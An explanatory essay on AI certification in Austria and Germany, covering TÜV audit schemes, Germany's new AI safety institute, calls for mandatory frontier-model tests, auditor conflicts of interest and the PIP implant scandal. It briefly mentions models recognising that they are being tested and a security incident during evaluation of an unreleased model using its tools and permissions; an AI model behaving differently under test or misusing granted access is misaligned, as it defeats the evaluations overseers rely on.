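The Austrian audit method has gone through most of the stages between a research paper and a routine test. TÜV Austria and the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University in Linz started work on it in 2019. The researchers knew how to test a learned function, and TÜV Austria had auditors and industrial customers.

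Testing organisations began with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and with applications of low to medium risk. An early account by Johannes Kepler University Linz describes the first certification projects, mainly in industry, and plans to move on to more safety-critical systems. This order was sensible because early mistakes would do less harm and errors were easier to count. For example, when a system checks painted parts for scratches, each part either has a scratch or doesn't, and a faulty test method would lead only to some rust.

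A paper can state that test data must come from the whole application domain, but it took audits of real products to find out how developers get this wrong. Once auditors have found an error, they can ask about it in every later audit. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, which joined in 2022, and TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria, also work on the catalogue.

Normally a standard would come next, so that competing laboratories apply the same method. So far, the only harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management, not testing. Even so, in September 2026 TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertised TRUSTIFAI's certification as already available to companies.

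Boiler inspectors also started work years before they had common rules. Starting early gives auditors experience that a standards committee lacks. But outsiders can hardly check a company that helps to write a test, sells it and does not publish the full catalogue. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) mentions "many customer projects" without giving a number. Outsiders would need to know how many systems were submitted, how many failed, and how often the certified ones went wrong in use to judge the scheme.

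The close partnership also mixes research and commercial roles. Thomas Doms, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that criticised the draft AI Act for its lack of statistical tests, is now a managing director of TRUSTIFAI, which sells such tests. This commercial interest doesn't affect whether the paper's mathematics is correct, but it does matter when weighing the paper's claim that other safeguards should come second to the statistical test, because that claim is a matter of judgement.

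### What the German partnerships have produced

The TÜV companies founded TÜV AI.Lab in 2023 to develop tests for all of them. One early product is the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool made with TÜV SÜD that helps companies find out which risk class their system belongs to. The lab also developed the first joint certification programme, which three partners tried out: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, a project in nursing care. It goes into regular operation in 2027, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. Companies can choose between three certificates, which Hesse describes as follows:

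| Certificate | What the assessors do |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Check basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk group |
| AI Risk Coverage | Assess the risks of a particular use, and check in documents and on site how the provider limits them |
| AI Assurance | Also test selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs |

Only the last description mentions tests of the system's behaviour. A customer who hears that a scratch detector "has a TÜV certificate" therefore has to ask which certificate it is and which properties the assessors selected.

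MISSION KI, a national initiative for AI and the data economy, produced a voluntary quality standard and a testing portal for systems below the high-risk threshold. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), from the German association for electrical engineering, VDE, presented both in November 2025. VDE developed the standard with the consultancy PwC, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, according to its *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025). The five organisations cover standards work, testing, consulting and research, but none is a supervisory authority.

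Authorities have a larger part in a yearly series of workshops that the BSI holds with the TÜV-Verband and the Fraunhofer institute HHI. Experts there assess how far auditors can examine AI systems in areas where safety or security is critical. *Towards Auditable AI Systems: From Principles to Practice* (2022), a paper from the series, proposed a "certification readiness matrix", a table for recording how well auditors can already check each property of a system in each phase of its life. Research funders can use such a table to see which tests are missing.

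The project ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI") develops and standardises test criteria, methods and tools, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Trustworthy AI Operations*. The institute has also published a related assessment catalogue, so Autischer and colleagues could try it out and criticise it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has produced evidence of how much laboratories disagree. Its first joint exercise included a comparison of laboratories, and none of the German partnerships has published a similar one.

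The German schemes also overlap. A company with a harmless chatbot could follow the MISSION KI standard, apply for the AI Core Check, or have the chatbot tested under TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), which has its own criteria based on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Competition may keep prices down, but customers will find it hard to tell which seal is stricter, and the company may well choose the least strict one.

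### Germany's new AI institute

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Until then the BSI had led this work. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes the institute as initially virtual. Its core is existing staff at the BSI, who deal with security, and at the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), who deal with safety. This core was working by early August, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August.

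Germany's AI Security Institute will evaluate the most capable AI models, advise the government on their risks and opportunities, and share security findings with businesses and civil society, but it will not regulate. Industry groups argued for this because developers may show more to scientists who cannot fine them. However, both of the institute's parent agencies have regulatory duties, so developers might wonder how widely information will be shared within those agencies. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, the government has not decided what happens when the institute's researchers discover a serious risk.

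The institute's size is also undecided. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper by the digital industry association, asks for at least 100 million euros for the first two years, in line with the UK's institute. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reports that in late October the government still had no concrete plans for the long-term organisation, staff or budget. Invest in Berlin announced that the institute had opened in the capital, but Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken have also competed to host it.

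A group of researchers had already drawn up a detailed concept. One of them, Kevin Baum, warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against building just another centre. Baum wants an umbrella structure that connects standards bodies, leading AI developers, German industry, science and the authorities. The TÜV-Verband welcomed the institute and also called for close links between research and practice.

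Such an institute would probably help the testers of ordinary products most by passing on methods. If its staff find a way to tell whether a model recognises a test, a TÜV auditor could use it on an AI customer service agent a year later. In return, the auditor could describe how agents fail in real companies, which the institute would not know because it mainly works with unreleased models.

### The call for mandatory tests

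On 21 September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for mandatory tests of particularly capable "frontier" models before their release. Authorities or publicly commissioned independent testing organisations could run the tests. The association's president, Dirk Stenkamp, cited recent security incidents as the reason for the demand. The TÜV-Verband also wants stronger market surveillance, more resources for the EU's AI Office and the new German institute, no further weakening of the AI Act, and international agreements that lead to binding safety rules.

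A few days earlier, *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) had reported the TÜV's view that involving testers only during development is not enough. The TÜV-Verband set out its longer-term position in a white paper with TÜV AI.Lab, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, which calls for independent tests, more testing expertise and an internationally binding safety framework.

The TÜV-Verband's proposal would go well beyond current law. Under the AI Act and the code of practice, the provider organises the evaluation of its own model, even where outsiders take part. As an exception, Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf when it lacks information or wants to investigate a systemic risk. The TÜV-Verband would make something like this a routine step before release.

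One strong argument for outside testing before release is that if a model can break into company networks, finding out afterwards may be too late. The developer has also spent heavily on the model, so it is badly placed to decide how thoroughly to test it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is an example of what outsiders can find when they see unpublished evidence.

Passing is harder to define for general-purpose models, because they have no equivalent of the pressure test for boilers. Even the hardest tests can become too easy within months, and models may recognise that they are being tested. A mandatory test could still measure what a model can do and compare this with the developer's safeguards, but the results would not be enough to declare the model safe in general.

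Testing the model alone would also miss some dangers. After an incident during the testing of an unreleased OpenAI model, Doms argued that evaluating individual models is no longer enough. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Cybersecurity Incident During AI Evaluation Highlights the Importance of Independent AI Assurance* (2026) traces the incident to how the model, its tools, its permissions and the technical infrastructure worked together. If a company later gives a tested model access to its payment system, it creates a combination that no test before release covered. Mandatory model tests would therefore supplement tests of finished systems but could not replace them.

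### Objections to the testers

The TÜV companies would probably profit from their association's demands. Stenkamp is also chief executive of TÜV Nord, as the TÜV-Verband announced after the election. The German parliament's lobby register records the same interest in other laws. In the Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), the TÜV-Verband says it wants a high level of protection and stresses the contribution of independent tests and notified bodies. TÜV Rheinland listed 26 regulatory projects in September 2026, according to the Lobbyregister (2026). One of them, in the Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), concerned the amendment that postponed the AI Act's rules and included tests of general-purpose models.

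An organisation may be right to demand something that it would benefit from. However, the government should get its estimates of the costs and benefits from a source without that interest.

Payment by the client is a more serious problem because it can affect the result of each test. In the Network's first exercise, one institute got a much better reading score from the same model because it had put more work into the prompts. A company that needed a high score and could choose its laboratory would go to the one that tried hardest. In a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score is favourable, it would prefer the one that tried least. This can happen without any auditor cheating, as long as methods differ and the customer chooses the laboratory.

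Critics may also doubt whether TÜV companies can test the most capable models. The three pilot partners of their joint programme were a software company, a police force and a nursing project. That experience is useful, but for testing a different kind of system. The white paper's call to build up testing competence implies that there is not yet enough. Testing organisations could hire specialists or contract them, but AI developers compete for the same people and pay well.

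Even good testers need access to the models they evaluate. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, its model capable of hacking, in 2026, the German government did not get access at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. A private testing company would have even less leverage than a government. A legal duty to submit models for testing would solve this for models on sale in the EU, though a developer could respond by releasing them there later or not at all.

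Tests can also slow small firms. Finding the 473 scratched parts for the scratch detector's recall test takes about 197 hours of inspection. This works out to 12 minutes per detector for a manufacturer that sells 1,000, and almost 20 hours per detector for one that sells ten.

The TÜV-Verband's *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026) agrees that small firms suffer most from delays, but attributes the delays to a shortage of accreditation. If a national accreditation body is not ready for a new law, qualified testers in that country have to wait while testers elsewhere start work. Large manufacturers can turn to their foreign branches, but small ones have to look for an alternative. The association wants accreditation bodies to publish which services they can actually deliver and how long these take. It also wants testers to have an automatic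 right to apply in another EU country if a service is missing. This would shorten the wait but not lower the price of the test.

The small-firm objection is weak against the September demand, because only a few large companies train frontier models and a test costs very little compared with training. It is much stronger against extending mandatory outside tests to recruitment software, which start-ups also sell.

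### Breast implants with a certificate

The best-known failure of paid certification in Europe involved a TÜV company and Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant manufacturer in the south of France. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

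TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the implants. PIP paid it to assess the company's quality system and design documents. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland's auditors made eight visits to the factory, all announced in advance. They did not examine business records or have implants tested. PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland considers itself a victim of the fraud and maintains that it did what the law required.

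Courts have disagreed about whether it should have done more:

| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV Rheinland is liable |
| 2015 | Court of Appeal, Aix-en-Provence | It is not liable |
| 2017 | European Court of Justice | A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but must act on signs that a device may break the rules |
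| 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | A patient's claim fails, because there were no such signs |
| 2018 | Court of Cassation, Paris | The 2015 judgment does not stand |
| 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | A notified body can in principle owe damages; a lower court has to re-examine a health insurer's claim |
| 2021 | Court of Appeal, Paris | TÜV Rheinland was negligent |

Litigation over compensation continued after 2021. The European ruling left the conditions for damages to national law, which is one reason women with the same implants have had different chances of compensation in France and Germany.

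The PIP case is strong evidence against relying on announced visits and documents. If a factory has forbidden material in plain sight on half its working days, the chance that eight surprise visits all miss it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent, whereas announced visits may miss it every time. Auditors could also have compared PIP's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it sold, and would have found that they did not match.

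The case is weaker evidence that payment by the manufacturer caused the failure. A state-paid inspector who announced every visit and looked only at paperwork would have been just as easy to fool. Payment may have made the auditors less willing to ask awkward questions, but the eight visits alone cannot show this.

A dishonest AI provider could cheat more easily than PIP did, by sending the laboratory a carefully tuned model and selling customers a cheaper one. If the product runs on the customer's own machine, testers can easily detect the switch by comparing a digital fingerprint of the certified model file with that of the file in a product bought under another name. If the model runs in the provider's data centre, they can take out an ordinary subscription and ask new test questions from time to time. Such checks cost little, but the contract has to allow them and someone has to carry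 them out.

### What could make paid tests more reliable

Under public commissioning, which the TÜV-Verband itself proposes for frontier models, an authority rather than the customer selects the testing laboratory and pays it, if necessary from a fee charged to all developers. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true values were typically higher.

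In the experiment, some factories had an auditor assigned at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results do not show how much the payment alone contributed. Findings about factory emissions in Gujarat also may not apply to language models in Berlin. But the experiment tested the mechanism that worries critics of paid certification, and no comparable trial exists for AI.

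The repeated measurements may be the easiest part to copy. If ten of a laboratory's 100 certificates are undeserved, an authority that re-tests five at random has a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. Re-testing 20 raises the chance to 90 percent. Even an agency with few specialists could manage some re-testing, particularly if it hired a competing laboratory.

Liability gives testers a reason to be careful, though the PIP case shows how long it can take to have any effect. It needs a special form for AI, because a detector that rightly passed will still miss some scratches, and even a sound test occasionally passes an inadequate system. If laboratories had to pay for every failure of a certified product, they would stop certifying or demand unreasonably large margins. Courts should instead consider whether the laboratory drew the test cases properly, kept them secret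 and followed up warning signs, which they can determine only if the laboratory has kept good records.

Accreditation is a useful minimum, because the accreditation body can withdraw it from a tester that does poor work. However, TÜV Rheinland was officially designated as a notified body throughout the PIP breast implant fraud, so official approval of the tester does not replace inspecting the product. After the scandal, the EU's 2017 medical device regulation required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples.

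Publishing methods is the easiest remedy. TÜV Saarland has put its criteria online as a list of keywords with short explanations, from which readers can learn what the auditors look at but not how well a system must do to pass. A useful publication would include the domain definition, the sampling instructions, the pass mark, the significance level and the number of earlier attempts. The test cases can stay secret, as in NIST's programme. Competitors and researchers could then repeat a test with new cases and show publicly if a laboratory was too lenient.

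The right mix depends on how many systems need testing. Public authorities can commission tests for a handful of frontier models, and the possible harm justifies the expense. The difficulty is finding testers who are good enough, so the German institute's unsettled budget is a more urgent problem than who wins the contracts. The authorities could not commission every test for thousands of ordinary high-risk systems, so published methods and random re-tests would be more useful for these than another seal.
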